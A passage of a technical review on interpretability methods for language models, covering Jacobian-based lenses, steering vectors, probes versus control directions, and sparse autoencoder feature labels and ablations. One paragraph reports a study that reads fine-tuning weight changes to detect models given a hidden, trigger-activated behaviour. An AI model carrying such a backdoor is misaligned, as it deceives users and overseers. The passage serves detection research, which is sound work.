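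In an independent test on GPT-2, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 did not help. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, which they consider acceptable because the lens is meant to reveal concepts that the model may use later. But the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on the following five tokens, which is a bigger problem because it should be better at those. Neither test covered unspoken concepts or involved changing activations, so the J-lens may still find control directions in GPT-2, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

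Even in large models, J-lens readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* attributes this to errors that accumulate as the derivative passes back through many layers. The R-lens changes how the derivative is calculated without changing the model's outputs. For normalisation, it treats ‖h‖ as a constant. The exact derivative of h/‖h‖ is zero along h, because lengthening a vector does not change its direction, but holding ‖h‖ constant makes the derivative along h nonzero. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the accompanying release, lists similar rules for the MLPs, where the calculation treats part of each nonlinear function as constant.

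The R-lens often found concepts at much earlier layers than the J-lens. In a question about the country where sushi originated, it gave "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. Because the R-lens no longer uses the true derivative, it needs its own causal test. On 30 two-hop questions, ablating the R-lens vector for the unspoken concept reduced accuracy much more than ablating the J-lens or logit-lens vector in nearly all models. The exceptions were two smaller models when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers. The R-lens also didn't improve the readings in the smallest models. Entropy neurons work through the size of the vector, which the R-lens treats as fixed, so it would be the wrong tool for studying confidence.

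Indirect effects matter for sparse autoencoder features too. The usual shortcut, applying the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction, often gives meaningless fragments. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) add the effects that arise when later parts of the model process the feature, and get coherent words for features that the logit lens cannot interpret. They suggest that later modules read features through subspaces specific to each layer, in which case comparing a feature with the output vectors alone would miss much of what it does. But coherence is only a first check, because a list of related words can still be the wrong description.

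### What averaging over contexts loses

A vector's effect depends on the context, but J_ℓ is the same matrix for every prompt. Suppose the later layers of the Paris–Rome model reverse the second entry in half the contexts and leave it unchanged in the other half. The local Jacobian is diag(1, −1) in the first half and diag(1, 1) in the second, so their average, J_ℓ, is diag(1, 0). The J-lens would then give Paris and Rome equal scores for every vector, although the second entry determines the answer in every context.

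*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) accounts for such cancellation by measuring both the size of a feature's effect and how coherent that effect is across contexts and across distances in the text. A feature can have a large effect in each context but almost none on average if the effect's direction keeps changing.

More data would not solve this problem. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) separates the error from using an average of local Jacobians from the error that remains with the best possible linear map. If f is the true function from layer ℓ to the final layer, μ is the average activation and W is the best matrix, the remaining error is

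ε² = E‖f(h) − (E[f(h)] + W(h − μ))‖²

In the example, the reversal depends on the context, so no single matrix can predict the second entry, and W does no better than the average Jacobian. The paper argues that both errors grow with the number of layers in between, which would explain why the J-lens fails in early layers.

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian across prompts to isolate a model's general tendency to express a concept. The Jacobian from a single prompt mixes that tendency with the particular use the model is making of the concept. The average settles quickly enough that a J-lens fitted on only ten passages did better than the other two lenses. Averaging suits a search for concepts that a model could put into words in many situations, but it is less suited to predicting the effect of one intervention on one prompt, since Shafran and Geva found that the best direction for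 promoting a concept changes with context.

A compromise is to average only over similar contexts. The J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each and combines them with weights chosen to make unspoken concepts readable. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested this lens on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with a hidden behaviour, such as steering the conversation towards a certain topic when a secret trigger appears. The paper identified the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights most and read them as words. With the J++-lens, a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, and higher than with the logit lens in all 12. The ordinary J-lens usually improved the ranking within single layers but rarely the ranking for all layers combined, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. The J++-lens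 also uses the R-lens's method of calculating derivatives, so the clusters may not account for all of the improvement.

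## Steering experiments: does the angle predict the effect?

A lens compares an internal vector with the model's output words. Steering research more often compares two internal directions, such as one that detects whether a text is in French and one that makes the model write French. Experiments show that training a detector and adding its direction to the activations works for some properties and fails badly for others. The angle between the two directions is a poor guide to whether it will work.

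### Building a direction

The usual steering vector is the difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋, between activations with and without a concept. A linear probe comes from training a classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. One classic version, linear discriminant analysis, gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the groups. The inverse discounts directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. Another method needs no activations at all. It takes the average unembedding row of words typical of the desired response and subtracts the average row of words typical of the opposite response.

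These methods can easily disagree. Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that the averages with and without a concept differ by (3, 1). Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 3, the second has a variance of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. The probe is then (1, 10). Suppose also that the row for "yes" minus the row for "no" is (1, −0.5), and that no layers come between the activation and the output:

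| Direction | Cosine with difference in means | Gap between groups, in standard deviations | Change in "yes" minus "no" for a step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (3, 1) | 1 | 1.9 | +0.79 |
| Probe, (1, 10) | 0.41 | 3.6 | −0.40 |
| Output rows, (1, −0.5) | 0.71 | 1.4 | +1.12 |

The probe is the best detector, but adding its direction makes "yes" less likely. The probe relies on the second coordinate, where the groups are easiest to tell apart, and raising that coordinate lowers the score for "yes". The output rows control the output most strongly but detect the concept least well. All three directions detect the concept to some extent, so calling any one of them "the" detection direction is misleading.

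### Detecting invented entities

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports such a gap in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. When asked about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. But from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones (AUC 1.000, where chance is 0.5).

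The paper describes two more detection directions. One was a difference in means, and the other was built from output rows by contrasting cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". Both separated the two groups almost perfectly, although the cosine between them was only 0.11. A refusal direction, also built from output rows, contrasted words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes". Its cosine was 0.12 with the output-row detector and −0.06 with the difference in means.

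Adding the difference in means made the model refuse less and make up more answers, the opposite of the intended effect. The paper suggests that this direction reflected differences in the wording of the prompts. The output-row detector worked better than the paper's title implies. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40% on 100 invented entities, and the model still answered all 50 real questions.

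In a smaller test on 20 invented entities, the same detector raised refusals from 60% to 85%, and the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detector raised them to 80%. The difference is one question, so this test gives no reason to think the refusal direction was the better control.

The paper also tests steering with the detector rotated 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On a harder set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. Steering clearly helped, but the paper reports no matching test of the unrotated detector, so the improvement may not be due to the rotation.

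### Why the cosine did not identify the steerable behaviour

The same paper describes a vector that could both detect a behaviour and change it. When asked for JSON, a format for structured data, Gemma-2-2B always wrapped its answer in code-block marks. The vector was the output row for the opening brace minus the row for the code-block mark. It separated wrapped from unwrapped answers, and adding it removed the marks on every test query. None of 100 random directions had that effect.

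The cosine could not have predicted that format would be easier to steer. When the paper built detectors for both behaviours from differences in means, the cosine was close to chance for both. The format detector was nearly at right angles to the direction that controlled format, and the detector for invented entities was nearly at right angles to refusal. The cosines of 1 for the steerable behaviour and 0.12 for the unsteerable one are not a fair comparison, because the 1 comes from comparing a vector with itself.

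A functional test, which used each direction as a detector, did distinguish the two directions. The direction that controlled format detected format almost perfectly, while the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUC of only about 0.7. This test seems more sensible than the cosine, but two behaviours are too few to establish that it works in general.

The cosine between the output-row detector and refusal stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, but the models behaved very differently when asked about invented entities. Llama-3.2-1B refused every question, Qwen-2.5-1.5B refused about 40%, and both Gemma models usually made something up. Instruction tuning hardly changed the cosine in Gemma-2-2B, moving it from 0.1197 to 0.1200.

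The paper interprets this consistency as a sign that language models learn detection and action as largely separate computations. The word lists suggest a simpler explanation. Both directions add the row for "I" and subtract the row for "The", while "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. There are ten words in the detection lists and eight in the refusal lists. If all the rows had the same length and were at right angles to each other, the shared words alone would give a cosine of

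(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√0.4 × √0.5) ≈ 0.11

The paper used the same lists for every model, so the values should be similar across models. Real rows differ in length and are not exactly orthogonal, which could explain some of the range. We can therefore learn little from the small positive cosine about how the models connect detection with refusal.

The samples were also small. Most conditions had 20 to 55 questions, and the steering tests on Llama and Qwen used 15 invented and 15 real entities each. The intervention was not effective on Gemma-2-9B, so the paper reports only that model's geometry. Steering with the difference in means still pushed the wrong way, which is a clear counterexample to the idea that good detection guarantees control, but these experiments cannot show how common such cases are.

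### How orthogonal vectors can act alike

Suppose later layers use only the first coordinate of an activation. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, −0.5) are at right angles, since 1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0. Adding either one raises the first coordinate by 1, so they have the same effect. The effects are equal only because the first vector is twice as long. If both had the same length, the second would have twice the effect.

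A model with thousands of dimensions has room for many orthogonal vectors with the same effect. In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, an automated search found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that made the model answer in computer code. The search started with one vector that had this effect when added at layer 8. It then looked for others, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones, that produced similar activations at layer 16. On a test prompt, roughly the first 700 gave almost the same next-token predictions as the original.

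Could all these vectors simply share a small component along one "code" direction g? If n orthogonal vectors each have a cosine of c with g, then

n c² ≤ 1

so for 800 vectors c can be at most 0.035. That is not much more than the 0.022 typical of random directions in this space, but a long enough vector could still carry a useful amount of g. The new vectors were indeed about three times as long as the original, and those tested at the original's length lost their effect.

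A further test counts against this explanation. If every vector contains the same amount of g, their average does too and should also produce code. The average of the first 20 vectors did not, although averages did produce code after being rescaled to the length of a single vector. The later layers therefore seem to respond nonlinearly, so large pushes in many different directions can lead to the same behaviour. The search was designed to find such vectors, so it shows that they exist but not that ordinary methods are likely to produce them.

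### Can behaviour identify a steering vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue more generally that steering vectors are not identifiable: no test of the model's behaviour can single out one vector as the true direction for a trait. They make three assumptions. The model is smooth enough for a linear approximation, the prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and steering has at least some effect on the output. A small step again changes the logits by αJv, where J is the Jacobian. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

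J(v + βv₀) = Jv

for every number β. Infinitely many vectors in different directions would then have the same effect.

The algebra is correct, but the three assumptions don't guarantee that v₀ exists. It exists only if the rank of J is lower than the number of coordinates, and the proof relies on evidence that this is roughly true in large models. A model has many more tokens than coordinates, so J could have full rank even if many directions have only a tiny effect. In that case, no direction would have exactly zero effect. J also varies with the prompt, so a vector with no effect in one context may matter in another. A safer conclusion is that many different vectors have nearly the same effect in any given context. The extremely uneven sensitivities of GPT-2 Small, described earlier, make this plausible.

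Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of ineffective directions from activations on 200 prompts. These activations varied substantially in only about 60 directions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, regardless of the model. And steering along directions in which activations rarely vary may still have a large effect.

A more direct test added random vectors at right angles to v. Scores for traits such as formality and politeness changed by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. However, when the added vector was as long as v, it shifted the logits 54–84% as much as v itself did in Llama and 85–105% as much in Qwen. In the terms introduced earlier, a random direction can have the capacity to change the output but too little alignment with the trait to promote it.

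Venkatesh and Kurapath cite a further comparison as support for equivalence, but their Qwen result is what one would expect without any special set of ineffective directions. Adding an orthogonal vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. In Qwen, the ratio of the two changes was between 0.67 and 0.73. Replacing a vector with an orthogonal one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the orthogonal one, so the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, if the model responded equally to every direction.

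Their main warning still holds despite these objections. A vector that makes text more formal may not be the model's own representation of formality, because other vectors may have the same effect. The vector is still just as useful for steering.

Ordinary steering vectors are a more natural example. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat from seven kinds of prompt. Some prompts included an instruction, some gave examples, and some already contained the answer. Cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on the prompts used, but no kind of prompt was clearly better for steering. Nadaf similarly found that the cosine between function vectors barely predicted whether they would work on each other's prompts.

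Two vectors that are equally effective overall can still help on different questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis that extends this work, found that behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind of vector were usually easy to steer with another, with many correlations above 0.8. On individual questions, the correlations were much weaker, and some were negative.

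### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Researchers sometimes treat orthogonality as a sign that two directions are independent, so that changing one leaves the other alone. This is true at the layer where the change is made, but later layers can mix the directions. Suppose that the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second:

(a, b) → (a, a + b)

Setting a to zero leaves b unchanged at first, but after the next layer the second coordinate is b instead of a + b. Intervening on one coordinate therefore affects the other, even though their axes are at right angles.

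*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing either of two orthogonal directions related to refusal made the other less prominent in the activations of later layers. The paper therefore proposes a stricter condition than orthogonality, called representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction not change how strongly the other is represented anywhere in the network.

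The condition is an improvement because it accounts for later layers. But it still measures representation by cosine similarity, so it does not require two directions to have separate effects on the output. Both could raise the score of the same word while leaving each other unchanged in every layer.

### What agreement among training examples predicts

The best evidence for using cosine in steering is that steering tends to work better when the activation differences averaged into the steering vector point in similar directions. Braun and colleagues used training examples that each contained a multiple-choice question, an answer that showed the behaviour and an answer that did not. They subtracted the activation for the second answer from that for the first to get a difference Δ_i, then averaged these differences to get the steering vector v. They defined directional agreement as the average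 cosine between Δ_i and v.

Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer of these reversals. This makes sense if consistent differences reflect a single direction for the behaviour and scattered ones reflect a mixture of things.

Some of the relationship with effect size may be due to length. If all the differences have length L, their average cosine with v is exactly

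‖v‖ / L

Differences that disagree partly cancel, so their average is shorter. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3, and each has a cosine of 3/5 with it. Braun and colleagues mostly added each vector without rescaling it, so datasets with high agreement tended to receive a stronger push. The thesis also found that the individual differences were longer in the more steerable datasets. However, length alone would not explain the smaller number of reversals, because weakening a small push does not normally reverse its effect.

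High agreement between differences does not always mean that the resulting vector will steer better. Prompts with instructions or examples produced much more consistent differences, and without a pre-filled answer, ten training pairs almost completely determined the vector for most datasets. Those vectors steered no better than the others, probably because the same instruction appears in every prompt and so adds the same component to every difference, whether or not that component affects the answer. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format than for choosing between formats.

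The thesis also found that steering worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along v. Along the directions of two trained classifiers, even the less steerable datasets separated with little or no overlap. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the thesis measured it on the 1,000 activations used for training. In the model's 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. (The perfect probe for invented entities is stronger evidence of detection, since the test left out each question in turn.)

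Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the tests to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability as the rate at which the desired answer gained on the alternative as steering became stronger. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

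‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (total variance of the first group + total variance of the second)

Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the six models, and the correlation for directional agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. Both still predicted steerability well after controls for the dataset, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.65 across all models, so the correlations were not due only to some datasets being easy to steer at any layer.

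To find out why these measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from a known concept direction and many interfering ones. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the recovered direction and the true one. It was only weakly related to the number of interfering directions and unrelated to how closely the directions overlapped. This suggests that the measures predict steerability because they reflect how accurately a direction was recovered from the training data.

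The experiment on artificial data had no later layers, so it could not test whether an accurately recovered direction controls anything. A concept might have a consistent direction that has no effect on the rest of the model. Bhattarai and Alhanai also stress that their results on real models are correlations, and they tested only multiple-choice answers. But agreement and signal-to-noise take little compute and have now predicted steerability in several model families, so they are a reasonable first check on a steering vector, while its cosine with another vector is not.

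### Language: a detector that also controls

For output language, a direction that detects the property well also controls it well. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, collected activations for translated sentences and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they varied most. Srivastav then chose the direction that best separated the two languages, and did not use steering results to make the choice.

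Adding the direction at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B made 99.4% of the characters in its answers to English prompts Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of equal length. Steering in reverse reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random direction left it at 86.6%. Steering also worked to some extent in the other six models tested, which came from four families and had up to 27 billion parameters.

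The results with random directions make it unlikely that just any sufficiently large disturbance would have switched the language. However, random steering did make some larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English, so the fair comparison is with random steering rather than no steering.

Random directions are also an easy standard to beat, and comparison with another sensible vector is a harder test. Srivastav compared two vectors in Qwen 3.5-2B, a principal component and a difference in means, both derived from activations that differed in language. With the sizes of the changes matched, the principal component switched the language about twice as often. It switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the difference in means, and Chinese to English in 47.5%, compared with 25.2%.

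Steering along the language direction also works better one way than the other. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of the outputs steered towards English reached it without excessive repetition, compared with 6.6% of those steered towards Chinese. As in the hiring experiment, the angle does not reveal this asymmetry. Steering worked better towards English in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included it, but neither direction was consistently better between Chinese and Spanish.

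### Hierarchies: when decoding and control separate

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied relations such as "Tokyo is part of Japan" and "Lionel Messi is a soccer player". They averaged Jacobians over many examples to approximate how a model turns the representation of Tokyo into that of Japan. They then inverted this map to find a direction for "part of Japan" among the representations of cities. Unlike a difference in means, their method therefore uses information about the layers in between.

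They tested each direction in two ways. Accuracy was the share of items for which the direction with the largest dot product named the right parent. Causality was the share for which subtracting the direction for the original parent and adding that for a new one made the new parent more likely. For example, the edit should make the model prefer Germany to France after "Paris is part of". In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages over five subject areas were:

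| Method | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Average representation of each parent's members | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Trained classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Inverted Jacobian map | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Random changes of the same size succeeded in only 0.14% of cases. The Jacobian method also clearly outperformed the trained classifier, which is a more informative comparison because both use labelled examples. In this table, the methods that were better at detection were also better at control.

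The pattern did not hold across models and subjects, and accuracy sometimes greatly overstated how much control was possible. On a set of examples that all four models could answer, Qwen3-14B had an accuracy of 0.80 for organisms but a causality of only 0.12, while Llama-3.2-3B had 0.90 and 0.65. Research topics were hard to control in every model, with causality between 0.12 and 0.19, although accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.69.

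Sakata and colleagues also trained the map on one subject and tested it on another. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs of subjects the edits almost never worked. There was some indication of this in the maps themselves, since the sets of directions they relied on overlapped less between subjects than within one. So some of the information that identifies a parent carries over from places to people or organisms, but the directions that change the model's answer mostly do not.

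## Removing single features: what they stand for and what they do

Building a steering vector usually requires examples with and without the target behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions, called features, at once from ordinary text, and software can give each one a short label, such as "birdwatching". Researchers often use these labels to choose which feature to amplify or remove, so it matters whether a label describes the feature's effect on the output.

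### How a feature gets its label

A feature has two vectors. The encoder row w determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction d is what the feature adds to the activation. In a basic autoencoder, the feature's strength at an activation x is

z = max(0, w · x + b)

where b is a learned constant. The feature's contribution, which ablation subtracts, is zd.

Researchers usually label a feature from the encoder side, by collecting the texts on which z is highest and having a language model describe what they have in common. This shows what the feature detects, but it involves no intervention, so a feature could respond reliably to birds and have no influence on what the model writes. They can also label it from the decoder side, by applying the logit lens to d and having a language model summarise the resulting list of tokens. This list reflects only the direct effect of d on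 the logits.

A label based on the text that activates a feature can differ from one based on the feature's effect on outputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was active mainly on text about business competition, but amplifying it promoted the concept of war. Together the labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would alone.

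To find out which labels describe effects best, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added a third kind, based on an intervention. They amplified each feature on 32 random passages and listed the tokens whose logits changed most on average. They then had the model continue open-ended prompts such as "I think" while they amplified the feature, and again while they amplified each of two random features. A second language model read the label and guessed which set of texts belonged to it. Guessing at random would succeed 33% of the time. For four groups of features, the success rates were:

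| Features | Activating texts | Vocabulary projection | Measured token change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 49.2% | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP | 34.0% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% |

The margins of error are two to three percentage points, so output-based labels have a clear advantage only in the first row. Projection, a static measure, did about as well as the measured change, except perhaps in Llama. This is a good result for geometry, but the measured change was an easy baseline to match. It averages over unrelated passages, so an effect that varies with context can cancel out, as it can in the Jacobian lens. With each of the three kinds of label, the second model still guessed wrong in more than 40% of cases.

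Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the first two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma features. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the projection gave a more general concept, for another 23% the labels described complementary aspects of the feature, and for 13% they had no clear relation. All of these labels had passed both the test of effect and a similar test of what activates the feature, so poor labelling alone is unlikely to explain the differences.

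Projection can even help find what activates a feature. Some features are "dead", meaning they were never active on the texts used for labelling. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these features' output tokens and descriptions to write prompts, which activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in the MLPs. They tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so some of the successes could be luck.

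### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, trace many failed steering attempts to the choice of feature. They distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input, from output features, which have an understandable effect on its output. Their scores for the two kinds of feature both start from the 20 tokens that rank highest when they apply the logit lens to d.

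The input score looks at the tokens on which the feature is most strongly active, and is the share of them that appear in the list of 20. The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest. If p is its probability, r its rank and |V| the size of the vocabulary, they calculate

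P = (1 − r/|V|) p

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is roughly the increase in the token's probability.

A feature's input and output scores can differ greatly. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B had an input score of 0.82 because its top tokens were all versions of "primary", as were most of the tokens that activated it. But its output score was only 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing a text after the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens were versions of "hair", and amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

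The "primary" feature has a coherent list of tokens, so a coherent list is no evidence that a feature affects the output. The list is probably coherent because Gemma-2 uses the same table for embeddings and unembeddings. Early in the model, the residual stream resembles the embedding of the current token, so the logit lens returns that token rather than the next one.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. A few features scored highly on both, but steering with them tended to produce words that commonly follow the top token. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

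To test whether the output score predicts steering, they counted how often the 20 listed tokens appeared in the steered text. The tokens appeared an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 times for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The score also helped when they considered only late layers, so its benefit did not come only from selecting those layers. However, a link between the score and the test result is not surprising, because both are higher when the same 20 tokens become more likely.

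AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test because it also rates whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. In an earlier evaluation, SAE steering had scored 0.19 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.14 at layer 31. After removing features with output scores below 0.1, Arad and colleagues obtained 0.55 and 0.47, which they describe as a two- to threefold gain. But their own run without the filter reached 0.29 and 0.39, so the filter accounts for factors of only 1.9 and 1.2. Filtering also seems to drop the concepts whose features fail, leaving concepts that are easier on average. Prompting alone scored 1.07 at both layers.

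### Do matching directions have matching effects?

Researchers also use decoder directions to decide whether two features are the same. A cosine near 1 between directions from autoencoders trained with different random seeds suggests that both autoencoders found the same feature of the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this by ablation in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors.

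Li paired the features of different autoencoders so that their decoder directions matched as closely as possible overall. For each pair, Li removed one feature and then, in a separate run, its partner. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the resulting changes in the model's output, the error is

‖Δ₂ − Δ₁‖² / ‖Δ₁‖²

A pair passed if its error was at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes was at most half as long as the first change. In a middle layer of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in a late layer of SigLIP and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary.

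A control experiment shows how little the decoder direction guarantees. Li made copies of the autoencoders that kept every decoder direction but exchanged the encoder rows among features. All 640 pairs tested had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, and none passed, because the paired features were active on different parts of the images. At the edited layer itself, before any later layer has acted, the error works out as

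1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across all image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions are identical and the overall strengths are equal, the error is 2 − 2ρ, so it is at most 0.25 only if ρ is at least 0.875.

Geometric similarity predicted results very well once it included both the encoder and decoder vectors. Li predicted that a pair would pass if its decoder cosine was at least 0.96 and the cosine between its encoder rows was at least 0.71, using thresholds fitted beforehand in a different setting. This rule was wrong for 57, 66 and 86 of the 2,560 pairs in the three settings. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been wrong for 304, 1,057 and 770. Calculating the error at the edited layer was more accurate still, with 23 to 34 mistakes.

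The layers after the edit weakened the correlation between the error at the edited layer and the error at the output. The rank correlation was 0.98 for both late layers, where only one more layer followed, and 0.86 for the middle layer, where six followed. Language models have many more layers than these vision models, so the correlation could be weaker in them.

### Removing one feature in many contexts

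Li compared two features on the same images. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed one feature from many contexts and tested whether the effect stayed the same. They used Gemma-2-2B and three types of autoencoder, all trained on the residual stream after layer 12.

At that layer, the geometry is as simple as it could be. Removing the feature always moves the activation along −d, and only the distance varies, so any two removals have a cosine of 1. The later layers then process each altered activation together with the rest of the prompt. The effect in context i is

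Δ_i = logits without the feature − logits with it

Both runs use the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so reconstruction errors do not count as part of the effect. Hoang and colleagues measure agreement by the average cosine over all pairs of the n contexts:

A = Σ_(i≠k) cos(Δ_i, Δ_k) / (n(n − 1))

If A is at least 0.80, they classify the feature as a "directed ray", meaning that it has one stable direction. The effects can still follow a simple pattern when A is low. Suppose removing a feature moves the logits one way in two contexts and exactly the opposite way in two others. Of the six pairs of contexts, two have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so A, the average, is −1/3 even though all the effects lie on one line. They therefore also test for opposite effects along a line, several clusters of directions, and effects that fit into a few dimensions.

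The first group of features came from four tasks that the model had to work out from the prompt: copying the word that followed an earlier pattern, learning labels for random words, applying invented rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and translating words in the same way as the examples. Hoang and colleagues chose features that were active in nearly every example of a task, whatever the words were. Removing nine of these features together from one autoencoder cut accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

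The second group came from a test of factual knowledge, in which an automated search selects features that can change the country a model assigns to a city without changing other facts about it. The results for both groups were:

| Classification | Prompt tasks, all autoencoders | Facts, ReLU | Facts, TopK | Facts, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stable direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Other recognisable structure | 3 | 1,090 | 435 | 533 |
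| Diffuse or unresolved | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No label | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total eligible | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

The last three columns are the three types of autoencoder, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. Stable directions made up 1.3% of the first group and between 0.06% and 1.2% of the second. The factual features more often had some structure, typically spread over several dimensions. The total of 239 is a sum across tasks and autoencoders, so features shared between tasks are counted once for each task. It also includes 57 features from the translation task, which depends partly on vocabulary the model has already learned.

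Many features received no label, which limits the conclusions. The search for factual features selected 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 features, but 5,185, 1,661 and 1,904 of these, respectively, had too few measurable effects to analyse. Among the eligible features, "no label" means that the data fitted neither a recognisable structure nor the criteria for a diffuse effect. These features did not qualify as stable directions, but there isn't enough evidence to call them diffuse. For the prompt tasks, the finding that effects are mostly diffuse is based on only 80 of the 239 features.

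The 0.80 threshold for a stable direction is also strict. If every effect has a cosine of c with some shared direction and the remainders are unrelated, two effects have a cosine of c² with each other, so reaching 0.80 takes a c of about 0.89. If a feature's effects all had a cosine of 0.7 with one direction, their cosine with each other would be only 0.49, yet someone steering with the feature might find its effect fairly predictable. The results show that nearly identical effects are rare, but features may still have a typical effect.

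The measure of agreement gives equal weight to all 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. Two removals could both make "France" less likely and differ mainly in their effects on tokens the model would never write. Weighting tokens by their current probability, as the sensitivity matrix G does, could change how many features look stable.

For the copying task, low agreement may even be a sign that a feature works properly. Removing a feature that helps the model copy should lower the score of "apple" when the word to copy is "apple", and of "car" when it is "car". These changes point in different directions, but in both cases the feature supports whichever word comes next in the earlier pattern. As with Nadaf's function vectors, no fixed list of tokens could describe such an effect. This explanation fits the results, but Hoang and colleagues did not test whether the feature consistently affects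 the correct word.

### Predicting how much steering a feature needs

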